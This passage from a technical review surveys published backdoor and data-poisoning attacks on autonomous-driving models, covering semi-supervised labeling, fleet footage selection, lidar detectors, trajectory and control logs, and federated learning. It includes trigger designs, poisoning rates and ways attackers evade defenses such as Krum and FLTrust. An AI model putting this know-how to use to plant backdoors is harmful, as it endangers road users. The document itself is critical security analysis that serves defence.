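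The poison must therefore look like the class the attacker wants. An attacker who wants the label "bird" adds the trigger to pictures of birds and leaves them in the unlabeled data. The model correctly labels them "bird" and learns to associate the trigger with that label. With a trigger of four small squares, this still succeeded at most about 10% of the time when 0.2% of the data, or 100 images, was poisoned. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this to the heavy alterations during training, which cut out random parts of each image and often remove the squares. A faint grid over the whole picture survived the cutting and succeeded more than 80% of the time for most combinations of five training methods and four datasets.

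Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, had more success with small squares, placing one in each corner of 500 images, 1% of CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 73.7% of the time on average against FixMatch, compared with 32.9% when the same images came with fixed, correct labels. It may have done better than Shejwalkar and colleagues' version because it used more poison and placed the squares differently. Results varied by class and were poor when the target class was automobiles or ships.

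Moderate distortion of the poisoned images made the model rely more on the trigger and raised the average to 93.6%. With strong distortion, the attack failed because the model confidently assigned the distorted images to many different classes, so the trigger again did not predict any particular class.

The backdoor also formed suddenly. For much of the training, its success rate stayed low while the model gave the target label to more and more poisoned images. Then the success rate jumped, and the backdoor caused the model to give the target label to almost all the remaining poisoned images, including some it had confidently placed in other classes. Connor and Emanuele suggest removing images whose pseudo-labels change rapidly, but they did not test this defense.

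### Is there a test on a driving detector?

All of these attacks on unlabeled data targeted image classifiers, mostly with tiny pictures. There appears to be no published experiment in which an attacker poisons only unlabeled driving footage and a detector then produces the false boxes, so the 0.1% and 0.2% figures are not estimates for a car. The triggers would also have to change, because adding a grid over the whole picture or squares in its corners requires access to the recording. An attacker could not produce them by leaving an object beside the road.

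The learning process in detectors is similar enough to be a concern. *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which a teacher model draws boxes on unlabeled images and a student trains on those whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Some versions then update the teacher's weights $\theta_t$ from the student's weights $\theta_s$:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s$$

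Here $\alpha$ is the share of the old teacher that remains after each update. The student trains on the teacher's mistakes, and each update passes part of what the student learned back to the teacher. Qi and colleagues' system does not use the smaller detector to update the labeler, so the smaller detector's mistakes cannot change the labeler.

*AutoDetect* (2025), which studies poisoning of military object detectors, argues that attacks on classifiers do not carry over directly to detectors, which must also locate objects. The closest driving experiment is *ShrinkBox* (2025), which plants a backdoor in the detector of a driver-assistance system by altering the boxes around cars. The system estimates distance from the height of the box, so a box that is too small makes a car seem farther away. The attacker changes the labels directly, but the experiment shows that a labeling model could do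 harm by getting only the size of a box wrong, much like the accidental error on the half-hidden Volvo.

### What tracking, lidar and confidence thresholds remove

Tracking objects over time is good at removing brief labeling errors. If a detector misses a parked car in three frames out of a hundred, the software can still fit a box to the car's points from all the frames and copy that box into the three. A trigger visible only from one angle might fail for the same reason. But if the automatic labeler mislabels an object throughout the vehicle's approach, tracking makes the wrong label look consistent.

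Suppose the software labels an object by majority vote over 20 frames. If a trigger makes it misread each frame independently with probability 30%, the chance that at least 11 frames are wrong is about 2%. At 70%, it is about 95%. Voting therefore makes a weak trigger less effective and a strong one more effective. Real errors are correlated because the same trigger is present in every frame, so voting would help less against a weak trigger than this calculation suggests.

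Much the same happens in space. Ghilotti, Brucker and colleagues, in *UniLiPs*, label lidar recordings without any human input. They use several image models to assign classes in the camera pictures, transfer the classes to lidar points, and combine the points from a whole drive into one map. Each point $p_i$ then takes the label $l$ with the highest score among its neighbors within 20 centimeters:

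$$S_l = \sum_j e^{-\|p_i-p_j\|^2/(2\sigma^2)} \, \delta(l_j = l)$$

Closer neighbors count more, and $\delta$ is 1 when neighbor $j$ has label $l$ and 0 otherwise. The formula corrects a few mislabeled points on a wall because correctly labeled points surround them. If most points on an object are mislabeled, it overwrites the correct labels instead.

Comparing camera and lidar data catches some errors that voting does not. Ghilotti and colleagues find moving objects by looking for lidar points that don't match the map of stationary things. A trigger that made an image model overlook a walking pedestrian would leave those points in place, and the software could still draw a box around the pedestrian. Lidar can also confirm that a flat object stands on a pole, but it would rarely reveal that an image model had misread the number on a speed-limit sign. In this system the classes come only from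 the image models, so the useful check for a wrong class is to compare their outputs. That check is weaker if the models share training data or a pretrained backbone.

Confidence thresholds remove labels the model is unsure about. This may stop a new or weak trigger, but a well-learned backdoor produces confident answers. Connor and Emanuele observed this when their poisoned images passed the threshold at almost the same time. Thresholds also vary widely. Qi and colleagues kept every box that scored above 0.1, while one of the methods Carlini attacked requires 0.95.

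In object detection, a strict threshold can also teach the model to ignore pedestrians. When the labeling software discards an uncertain box around a pedestrian, it usually keeps the image. If training then treats the unlabeled region as background, the model is trained to ignore the pedestrian there. An attacker could exploit this with an object that only has to lower the software's confidence. Leaving uncertain regions out of the loss would avoid the problem. *DriveFoundry* does something similar by masking uncertain judgments in its assessments of driving paths.

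### Reviewers who start from a draft

A draft box saves time because the labeler only has to adjust it, but the labeler may also be less likely to question it, especially when the error is small. An object that the model missed is even harder to catch because the reviewer has to search the scene for it. Chen and colleagues measured how close their drafts were to the final labels, but not how often people approved a draft that was wrong. A company could measure this by having people label some scenes without seeing the draft, as Qi and colleagues did with their five recordings.

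Many draft labels never reach a reviewer. If the software sends people mainly the labels it rates as uncertain, a backdoor error rated with high confidence gets through unless it is in the inspection sample. In the invented example above, 100 of a million clips had false labels. If inspectors check a random 1% of the clips, they will see one of the 100 on average, with about a 37% chance of seeing none.

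The reviewer's decision on that label could also affect later labels, because *DriveFoundry* retrains its labeling model on confirmed labels. Approving the error would reinforce it, while correcting it would give the model an example against the backdoor. Unreviewed errors could still reach the driving model, because the company inspects only a sample of its basic object labels.

Software can also point reviewers to unusual scenes rather than uncertain ones. Chen and colleagues ask the vision-language model to report modifications such as oversized tires or cargo racks, and Gemini flagged 17% of vehicles. The flagged modifications might include a trigger attached to a car, but they would also include many harmless accessories. If a reviewer recognizes a pattern, *DriveFoundry*'s version and provenance records should help the team find and redo other labels from the same model, including those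 nobody reviewed.

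## Fleet footage used for retraining

Labeling models and reviewers receive only the footage that cars upload, a tiny part of what the cameras record. An outsider who wants to poison fleet data therefore first needs a recording that meets the car's rules for what to upload.

### How a car chooses what to upload

Ashok Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, described how Tesla chooses which fleet footage to upload in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. Elluswamy said the fleet could provide 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could ever store, but did not say over what period. Tesla can select useful clips by setting fixed conditions, running small neural networks that recognize particular scenarios, or comparing the driving model's predictions with what happened next. Tesla calls these rules "triggers", but "upload rules" is a clearer name because they are unrelated to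 backdoor triggers.

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a patent application by Karpathy, describes a small network that scores a scene so that the car can decide whether to send part of the recording. The network computes the score from an intermediate result of a larger network that is already processing the sensor data. Developers can also request data they lack. *Systems and methods for remotely controlling data collection by a vehicle* (James and Olson, 2019), a patent for Toyota's research institute, describes a server that sends cars a request with defined parameters, and the cars collect event data in response.

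Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* tells owners that fleet-learning clips may be several megabytes and that cars collect them "only in limited scenarios". One uncompressed color frame from a 5-megapixel camera is about 15 megabytes, so these clips must be heavily compressed. Compression could destroy faint pixel changes that an attacker made beforehand, but a traffic cone would still be visible in the compressed clip.

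Selection of footage continues after upload. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles and describes a program called Meteor that searches the collected video for situations the driving model handles badly. Meteor proposes a reason for a failure, such as low obstacles that blend into the road, then looks for similar scenes to test that explanation. If the weakness is real, Meteor selects examples for training.

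### When selection helps an attacker

An ordinary-looking frame with a trigger in it will probably never be uploaded. Elluswamy said that a random sample of fleet data would be mostly "boring highway driving", which the upload rules are meant to exclude. The attacker doesn't know which rules are active and can't easily tell whether a passing car uploaded anything.

Choosing footage by comparing the model's predictions with what happened could make some poisoned clips more likely to be selected. If the driver of a fleet car swerves around an object that the model would have driven past, the mismatch could cause the car to upload the clip. A human reviewer might still reject it because the driving looks wrong.

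Rules that favor novelty, such as the score Xu and colleagues propose, also limit repetition. A clip of a strange object on a street corner is no longer novel once the training set contains a few like it.

Suppose 400 participating cars pass the object each day and one in 50 uploads a clip. The attacker gets 240 clips in 30 days. If the developer keeps at most five clips from any one place, it discards the other 235, and an attacker who wants 300 clips in the training set needs objects in 60 places.

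Meteor might ignore a single staged scene, because Mobileye says it does not chase unrepeatable events. If the attacker repeats the scene in many places, it becomes the kind of recurring failure that Meteor is designed to find. Mobileye then uses a simulator, Genario, to vary the scene's weather, light and obstacle positions. Genario places the obstacles itself, so its labels for them should be correct and would work against a backdoor that hides them. A wrong example of how to drive past the obstacle could be harder to correct this way if the simulated scenes copied it.

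### Staging, tampering and breaking in

Someone who stages a scene for passing cars controls only what the cameras see. Elluswamy said of the rare events in Tesla's clips, "You can't stage this that easily", because the surroundings and the speeds of all the vehicles have to be right. He was arguing for using a large fleet, but attackers face the same difficulty. An attacker can easily leave an object beside the road but can't easily get three cars into the right positions around a stranger's Tesla.

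An attacker who owns a fleet car can stage a scene and choose how the car drives through it. Tesla collects recordings from private owners who opt in to fleet learning. However, Tesla's software, rather than the owner, selects what to collect, so the attacker's recordings still have to meet the upload rules.

An attacker who tampered with the car's computer or data logger could edit a recording or make an ordinary one look as though it had met a rule, provided that the server accepted the result. One car should supply only a small share of a fleet's clips, but a developer can enforce a limit only if it knows which clips came from the same car. In an older statement reported by WonderHowTo, Tesla said that clips were not linked to a vehicle identification number and that nobody could search for clips from a specific car. This protects owners' privacy, but it would also stop an investigator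 who found one forged clip from finding the same car's other clips, unless the system kept some anonymous identifier.

Someone who breaks into the upload or storage systems can wait until the company has selected which frames to keep, then alter them. Depending on which account they compromise, they may also be able to change labels, maps and logged steering. The attacks in much of the published work on poisoned driving records require this level of access, even when the papers describe a less powerful attacker. Vehicles that send model updates instead of footage bypass the upload rules.

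### Lidar scans labeled by car owners

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), assume that developers collect lidar scans from users of self-driving cars and that those users usually draw the bounding boxes themselves. The second claim is uncited and hard to believe, because drawing accurate 3D boxes is skilled work and a company would have little reason to trust a customer's boxes. Tesla and Mobileye pay annotators to do it. The attack better fits a public dataset, which the paper also names as a source, or a seller of labeled scans.

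The trigger is an object on a car's roof, and the backdoored detector fails to see the car. To choose the position, the attacker trains a substitute detector of the same design as the victim's and solves

$$\max_{\tau_c} \sum_{x} D\big(f(x),\, f(x - v + v')\big)$$

Here $\tau_c$ is the position of the object, $x$ is a scan, $v$ is the car's points in that scan, and $v'$ is the same points with the object added. The function $f$ gives the features that the substitute detector computes, and $D$ is the distance between two sets of features. The attacker picks the spot on the roof where the object changes the features most, adds the object there on cars in the poisoned scans, and deletes those cars' boxes.

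The researchers added poisoned scans to 3,187 clean ones from KITTI. With about 520 poisoned scans, or 14% of the training set, a ball with a radius of 40 centimeters hid 92% of cars. A ball placed at random on the roof hid 74%. With about 65 poisoned scans, or 2%, the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

In a physical test at a poisoning rate of 14%, Zhang and colleagues put a cargo bag on a Honda sedan and drove toward it with a lidar. The detector missed the sedan in 96% of 187 frames. When they replaced the bag with a cardboard box or a suitcase, it still missed the sedan in 76% of frames. They count this as robustness, but it also means ordinary vacation luggage could trigger the backdoor. Test drives would probably reveal that, and a large fleet would supply many correctly labeled cars with luggage on the roof.

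A second version of the attack doesn't depend on the doubtful premise about labels. It leaves every real car and box unchanged and adds clusters of points that resemble a car to the detector but not to a person. Each cluster carries the trigger and has no box. When 50 online participants looked for vehicles in these scans, they identified the fake ones in only 13.5% of their observations. An honest annotator would probably leave most of the clusters unboxed too, so the attacker wouldn't need to control the labels. This version hid 75% of cars in the KITTI test and the sedan with the cargo bag in 94% of frames. The attacker would still have to edit the scans, either by tampering with a logger or by supplying the data.

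### Poisoned trajectories

In trajectory prediction, an attacker can control the label by driving the nearby vehicle whose path the model learns to predict. This is harder in imitation learning, where the label comes from the fleet car's own driver, because a driver who isn't working with the attacker will usually react sensibly to a staged obstacle.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues presented an early demonstration that prediction models could learn a maneuver as a trigger at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. But an attacker couldn't carry out this attack just by driving, because it also requires bending the lanes on the map, which means editing the developer's stored data or supplying it.

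The paper's supplement tests two defenses. Smoothing the recorded tracks before training reduced the attack's success by less than three percentage points, while clean accuracy fell from 95% to 74%. (Some of the supplement's tables swap the original figures for clean accuracy, 95%, and attack success, 91%, so it is unclear which is which.) Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also plotted a model's internal features and saw no separate cluster of poisoned examples. This is weaker evidence, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the full set of features.

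Messaoud (2024), in *Trajectory Prediction Backdoors*, found that a backdoor worked even when the vehicle performing the trigger maneuver was behind the one whose path the model was predicting. Drivers have little reason to respond to a car behind them, so the model had learned a spurious correlation. None of the automated defenses that Messaoud tested, including clustering and a check for vehicles leaving the road, did better than a person inspecting random samples. *Manipulating trajectory prediction models with backdoors* reports more success with a defense that runs while the car drives and ignores any nearby vehicle to which the model gives an abnormally high weight. This defense lowered attack success at intersections, at roundabouts and on multi-lane roads.

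### When the driver's action is the label

Imitation data is hard to review because there are many valid ways to drive in a given situation, as Mobileye's *Driving the long tail* notes. Elluswamy showed a car crossing into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle and called this obviously right because the road ahead was clear. If an attacker crossed over in the same way beside a chosen object, in many places, reviewers would struggle to fault the recordings.

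In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested poison of this kind without changing any of the driver's actions. Behavioral cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. They used a racing game with 96-by-96-pixel images and five possible actions, and the expert driver was another trained program. They added a 3-by-3-pixel red square to the top left corner of some frames in which the expert pressed the gas.

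Marking 5% of those frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to change how the network responded to the square. In one set of runs, the network chose "gas" on 96% of images with the square, compared with 31% for a network trained on clean data. Its average score in the game barely changed, from 841 to 839.

Unlike the attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, this one worked without making the images harder to recognize, probably because a single image often doesn't determine the action. A driver may accelerate or coast on the same stretch of road, so the square helps the network predict the action when the road alone isn't enough. If that is the reason, imitation learning may be easier to poison with correct labels than object recognition is.

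Timing made a large difference to the damage. Kalra and colleagues allowed the attacker to show the trigger 100 times per run. Showing it at random moments reduced the score only from 833 to 795. Then they chose moments with low entropy

$$H = -\sum_{a} \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ for image $s$. Low entropy means the network considers only one action suitable, as in a sharp bend, and the attacker used the trigger only if that action wasn't "gas". The average score fell to about −4,700, though it varied widely between runs.

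Kalra and colleagues assume that the attacker can edit the entire dataset and later read the network's output probabilities while it drives, but an outsider could do neither. The square also stays in the same corner of the image, so a physical version would have to be on the victim's camera or windshield. The experiment shows how easily a network learns such an association, but the 2.31% figure doesn't indicate how many fleet clips an attacker would need.

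### Triggers made of several moving cars

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, trigger a backdoor with other vehicles' movements. When two cars pass the victim car at the same time, one on each side, it suddenly turns left or brakes. The driving model is trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded actions, each with a number (the reward) that rates how good it was.

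The attackers define a trigger with rules about where each vehicle must be and when. For example, vehicle $i$ may have to enter a region $R$ between times $t_s$ and $t_e$. Software simulates the attacking cars, scores how well they meet the rules, and varies their starting positions and speeds until the score is positive. The attackers then add these drives to the training data, replacing the victim's action with a dangerous one and changing the reward to match.

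With 10% of the data poisoned, the simplest trigger made the best-performing driving model fail to reach its destination in every test. On the hardest roads, a trigger in which one car brakes while another overtakes caused failure in 56% of tests, compared with 21% without it.

The model trained only by imitation learned the backdoor less reliably. On easy roads, it failed in 90% of tests with the trigger and 33% without it. On hard roads, it failed in 31% of tests with the trigger and 35% without it, so there is no sign that the backdoor caused failures there.

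At first, the poisoned model also turned left when only one car passed. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added one near-miss example, in which the victim drove normally, for every poisoned one. False activations on easy roads then fell from 100% to zero. An attacker therefore has to supply twice as many staged drives or risk the backdoor activating in ordinary traffic.

The paper presents the attacker as a malicious annotation firm and points out that well-known driving datasets used outside labelers. But those firms mark objects in recordings, while the victim's steering and throttle come from the car's log and software normally computes the rewards. An annotator would therefore have no reason to edit the controls or the rewards, and the attack needs somebody who can rewrite the stored dataset. A group of drivers could imitate it with their own fleet car in the middle, but they would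 have to swerve on cue in many drives and get the clips selected for training. The experiments also gave the model a list of speeds and positions from the simulator rather than camera images, which probably made the pattern easier to learn.

### Logs used to tune the controls

Poisoned logs can also affect the software that carries out a planned path. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl* (2026), attack the controllers that keep a car in its lane or at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. A common type, the PID controller, has only three adjustable numbers, $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$:

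$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i T_s + K_d \frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

In cruise control, $e_k$ is the error in the following distance at step $k$, $T_s$ is the time between steps, and $u_k$ is the resulting command to accelerate or brake. The three terms respond to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Engineers can use recorded drives to set the gain on each term, and the attacker alters those recordings.

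The aim is a controller that behaves normally except when the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a particular rhythm. The attacker changes the log to maximize

$$\|G\|_\infty = \sup_{\omega} \sigma_{\max}\big(G(e^{j\omega})\big)$$

$G$ describes how the controlled car responds to a disturbance with frequency $\omega$, and $\sigma_{\max}$ expresses the strength of that response as one number. The formula gives the largest amplification across all frequencies. Each change to the log must be small, and the resulting controller must remain stable, because the engineers would discard an unstable one.

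In the test scenario, the attacker drives in front of an ordinary car, and the victim follows behind it. The attacker brakes and accelerates in a cycle of about 11 seconds, and the ordinary car copies the movement. The victim's controller exaggerates and mistimes it, braking when it should accelerate and then speeding up as the gap closes. In one simulated run at 72 km/h, the victim hit the ordinary car at a relative speed of 19 km/h, while the attacker drove on undamaged.

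When the attacker's strongest acceleration and braking were between 3.5 and 5 m/s², every simulation with a poisoned controller ended in a crash. At 3 m/s² or less, 33% of runs crashed with the PID controller and 78% with LQR, another common type. Clean controllers never crashed. The 100% crash rate therefore applies to fairly violent driving. Elluswamy called braking at 4 m/s² "not a light amount". The victim also had no separate system to detect the danger and take evasive action, a limitation Burbano and colleagues acknowledge.

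In a lane-keeping test, the rhythm came from patches on the road, and a car steered by the poisoned PID controller moved 62% of its width into the next lane. The cruise-control attack also worked on small robots in a laboratory, where robots with a poisoned controller crashed in half the runs with the gentlest maneuver and in all runs with stronger ones.

The required changes to the log can be tiny. For the LQR lane-keeping controller, altering 10% of the logged values, each by at most a thousandth of the largest value in the log, raised the peak amplification from 1 to about 2.5. An automated search for dangerous maneuvers found no crashes in 30 runs against the poisoned LQR cruise controller and one crash in 30 runs against the PID version. Its maneuvers were always aimed at closing the gap immediately, while the attack has to let the gap grow first.

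Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker has compromised the data loggers in a developer's test vehicles, or a supplier or shared repository that provides the logs. The attacker calculates the changes to a log using its original contents, the tuning method and a model of the car's dynamics. Tampering with a customer's car would work only if the developer tuned its controllers on customers' recordings.

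A controller with so few adjustable numbers is also easier to inspect than a neural network, because engineers can compute its amplification at every frequency and look for an unexpected peak. For LQR controllers, Burbano and colleagues also present a tuning method that guarantees a limit on the amplification as long as nobody has changed any logged value by more than a set amount. A simpler defense, penalizing large settings, reduced the peak for PID controllers but not for the LQR cruise controller.

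## Federated learning across vehicles

In federated learning, the recordings stay in the car, so a carmaker can't inspect a suspicious frame. The server receives only an update, a list of millions of numbers, and the carmaker has to judge it from those numbers.

### How one vehicle's update moves the shared model

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the vehicles and sends them the current weights $\theta^t$. Each chosen vehicle $k$ trains on its own data and returns its update $\Delta_k$, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The server then adds a weighted average of the updates to the shared model:

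$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta \sum_{k} q_k \Delta_k$$

The shares $q_k$ add up to 1, and $\eta$ is a step size, which is 1 if the server simply averages the vehicles' models. In the standard method, federated averaging, a vehicle's share is proportional to the number of examples it trained on.

In a simplified example, a single weight makes the model respond to a red square, and its value is 0.20. Ten vehicles train for one round, and their updates count equally. Nine have no red squares in their data, so they leave the weight unchanged. The tenth trains on poisoned images and returns a change of +0.50. The average change is +0.05, so the shared weight becomes 0.25, and every vehicle chosen for the next round starts from that value. Training on clean data does little to lower it again, so another poisoned update would add to the first.

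The tenth vehicle can also increase its share by overstating how many images it has. If it claims 540 when the others have 60 each, its share rises from 10% to 50% and the shared weight goes to 0.45. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) gives every vehicle the same share for this reason. The attacker can instead multiply the update by ten. The server then averages +5.00 with nine zeros, and the shared weight becomes 0.70, the value in the attacker's own model. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists this trick as model replacement.

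### Poisoned recordings and invented updates

An attacker can multiply an update only if they control the software that sends it. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the examples stored on the device, and the device's software computes the update as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and submits whatever numbers they like.

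Model poisoning can reproduce any data poisoning attack, but the reverse isn't true. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x, y)$. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training examples could make the normal software compute a gradient of 7, but an attacker who writes the update directly can include one.

For cars, the distinction is partly about who could carry out the attack. If the car makes its labels from its own driving, an owner could poison the data without touching a computer, for instance by placing red squares beside the road and turning right at each one. Editing stored images or labels requires access to the car's storage, and forging an update requires control of the training software. Hu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can only change data usually doesn't know how the server screens updates. They can still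 split a trigger among several vehicles so that no single update contains the whole pattern.

### A red square and a right turn

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) tested a backdoor of this kind on real driving images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, which a fleet collected in 14 European countries. The network predicts the car's path from a single camera image, as 17 points along the road ahead. The labels come from the car's recorded position, so no annotator is involved.

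The simulation had 40 vehicles, four of them malicious, and ran for 30 training rounds. In each round the server picked ten vehicles at random, and each one trained on 60 new images. The malicious vehicles pasted a red square at a random position in 18 of their 60 images (30%) and bent the last five points of the path to the right. On average, one of the ten chosen vehicles was malicious, so 18 of the 600 images in a round (3%) were poisoned. The total over 30 rounds was about 540 poisoned images, well within the range of published attacks on centrally trained models.

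With these numbers, the server picks no malicious vehicles in about 30% of rounds and two or more in about a quarter. Garg and colleagues observed that even when a defense blocked the attack in some rounds, a single successful round passed the trigger to every vehicle that trained afterward.

They chose the 30% by experiment. With much less poison, the model never learned the trigger. With much more, the server could easily identify the vehicle as malicious, and the backdoor stopped working because nearly every image contained the square. The square's color made no difference, but it had to be larger than about 5% of the image height. Only a turn worked as the false path; attempts to make the car go straight or zigzag failed.

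The clean score in the table is the prediction error on ordinary test images, averaged over the last ten rounds. The triggered score is calculated the same way, still against the true path, after the researchers pasted the square into those images. A successful backdoor should have a low clean score and a high triggered one.

| Defense | Difference | Clean score | Triggered score |
|---|---|---|---|
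| Multi-Krum | 0.06 | 3.24 | 3.30 |
| Loss Defense | 0.19 | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| LossFusion | 0.20 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| PCA Defense | 0.21 | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| None | 0.33 | 3.19 | 3.52 |
| FLTrust | 0.39 | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| Loss-based rejection | 0.39 | 2.92 | 3.31 |

(The paper prints 0.33 as the difference for loss-based rejection, but its own scores give 0.39.)

Even without a defense, the trigger raised the average error by only about 10%, partly because the average covers all 17 points and the attack moved only five. The paper doesn't give the average error for a model that follows the false path completely, so readers can't tell how far to the right the predictions moved. It also doesn't give the error with the trigger for a model trained on unpoisoned data, and a red square that covers part of the road could raise the error a little by itself.

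Garg and colleagues conclude that none of the existing defenses effectively countered the attack. The Multi-Krum result is hard to reconcile with that, since its difference of 0.06 is less than a fifth of the difference without a defense. They respond that Multi-Krum's clean score is large and that, when they inspected its predictions, these still followed the false path. But the clean score is 3.24, compared with 3.19 without a defense. The inspection is better evidence, but they don't say how many images they looked at. They also describe Loss Defense and LossFusion as effective in one passage and say in another that the attack evaded every defense. A fairer reading of the table is that three or four of the defenses weakened the backdoor and none clearly removed it.

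The paper also includes a photograph of someone beside a road holding up a computer screen with the red square on it. The backdoored model wrongly predicted a turn to the right. When the researchers edited the person out of the picture, the prediction became reasonable. The edit removed both the person and the square, so this pair of images can't show which of them changed the predicted path.

### How a server screens updates

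The defenses in the table work in different ways. Some compare the updates with one another and distrust the unusual ones.

Trimmed mean takes each weight separately, sorts the values that the vehicles sent, drops a few of the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. In the red-square example, dropping one value at each end would discard the +5.00 and leave the shared weight at 0.20.

Krum compares whole updates. For each vehicle it adds up the squared distances to the most similar other updates,

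$$s_k = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k} \|\Delta_k - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of vehicle $k$'s nearest neighbors. The update with the lowest score becomes the result for the round, and the server discards all the others. Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring updates and averages them, which wastes less of the honest vehicles' work. To set these rules up, the server needs an estimate of how many vehicles are malicious. Garg and colleagues used the true number, an advantage that a real operator wouldn't have.

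FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes itself, $\Delta_0$, from a small clean dataset. The measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0) = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\| \, \|\Delta_0\|}$$

The score is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, and vehicles with higher scores get more weight. Hu and colleagues object that a server often has no clean data, since federated learning is meant to avoid collecting data centrally. The objection is fair for phones but less so for cars, because a carmaker usually has recordings from its own test vehicles.

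Loss-based rejection filters updates by their effect on the model's error rather than by their similarity. The server tests the averaged model on its own validation images with and without each vehicle's update and removes the vehicles that increase the error most. Garg and colleagues found that two malicious updates can partly cancel each other. Removing either one then makes the model worse, so the server keeps both and removes honest vehicles instead. Loss Defense tests each vehicle's model before averaging. LossFusion runs both loss-based rejection and Loss Defense and keeps whichever result has the lower error.

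Norm bounding is simpler than any of these. If an update is longer than a limit $\tau$, the server shrinks it to length $\tau$. This stops an attacker from gaining influence by multiplying an update by ten, but it does not change a malicious update that is already within the limit.

### Why a backdoor update can pass for an honest one

In Garg and colleagues' experiment, a malicious vehicle trained on 42 unaltered images and 18 altered ones, so most of its update came from ordinary learning. The resulting model also performs well on images without the square, and the server's validation images have no squares. Checking the model's error on those images therefore reveals little wrong, and comparing the vehicle's update with the others shows that it mostly agrees with them.

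Differences between honest vehicles make the similarity check harder. Suppose each honest update consists of a common part of length 1, which every vehicle learns, and a part of length $s$ that reflects the roads that vehicle drove on. If these parts are all at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity of two honest updates is

$$\frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

Suppose a malicious update is 70% honest learning and 30% backdoor, with the backdoor part at right angles to everything else. If the vehicles see nearly the same roads, with $s = 0.2$, two honest updates have a similarity of 0.96, while a malicious and an honest one have 0.89, a gap that a server comparing updates could detect. If the roads differ a lot, with $s = 1$, the figures are 0.50 and 0.48. The backdoor is as large as before, but it is hidden by the differences between honest updates, such as those from Norway in winter and Spain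 in summer.

These numbers are invented, and real updates are messier. Garg and colleagues distributed their images among the vehicles at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. This made the honest vehicles unusually alike, so the experiment was an easier test of similarity-based defenses than real driving would be.

An attacker who can write the update directly has more options. Hu and colleagues describe attackers who train with the loss

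$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{class} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{cosine}$$

The first term trains the backdoor into the model, and the second penalizes updates that point away from the honest ones. A larger $\alpha$ makes the attack stealthier but weaker. To counter this, the paper's own defense amplifies the largest components of every update before comparing the updates, and amplifies them more when the updates look suspiciously uniform. It still relies on most of the vehicles in each round being honest.

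Garg and colleagues used a similar idea to ruin a model's predictions rather than plant a backdoor. Each malicious vehicle first trained an honest model, then trained a second one to maximize its error while staying close to the honest one. The final model's error, normally about 3, rose to 484 under FLTrust and to more than three million under trimmed mean, but stayed at 3.0 under Loss Defense. An ordinary test would expose a model that bad, but the result matters for backdoors because it shows how far an update can go wrong while still looking similar to the others.

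### Traffic lights and wet roads

More recent experiments on camera images look better for the defender, though they don't measure hidden triggers.

*An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Mia and Amini, 2025) compares 14 ways of combining updates from 20 simulated vehicles, five of them malicious, that train a traffic light classifier. In one attack, the malicious vehicles added triggers to their images, changed the labels and enlarged their updates. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 51.3% with plain averaging, but was 98.6% with Krum, 99.4% with trimmed mean and 98.2% with FLTrust.

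Those are accuracies on ordinary images, and a model with a perfect backdoor could still score 99% on them. The study doesn't report how often the trigger worked. The 51.3% probably comes from a broken model that gives the same answer for almost every image, rather than from a backdoor, because several unrelated failures in the same comparison ended at 51.2%. Enlarging the attack's updates made them obvious, and the rules for removing outliers filtered them out.

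In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos study a subtler attack on a model that classifies the road surface from camera images, so that the car can slow down before it reaches standing water. Malicious vehicles relabel every "water" image as "dry" without changing the images. This attack, called targeted label flipping, uses no trigger, so the trained model makes the mistake on any wet road. In the simulation, 30 of the 100 vehicles were malicious, and the server picked 20 vehicles per round for 60 rounds. The table shows the results for one of the six networks tested.

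| Training | "Water" recognized | "Water" classified as "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| Attack, plain averaging | 38.1% | 33.0% |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 46.5% | 27.0% |
| Attack, Krum | 4.9% | 69.3% |
| Attack, *FedTrident* | 84.4% | 3.9% |

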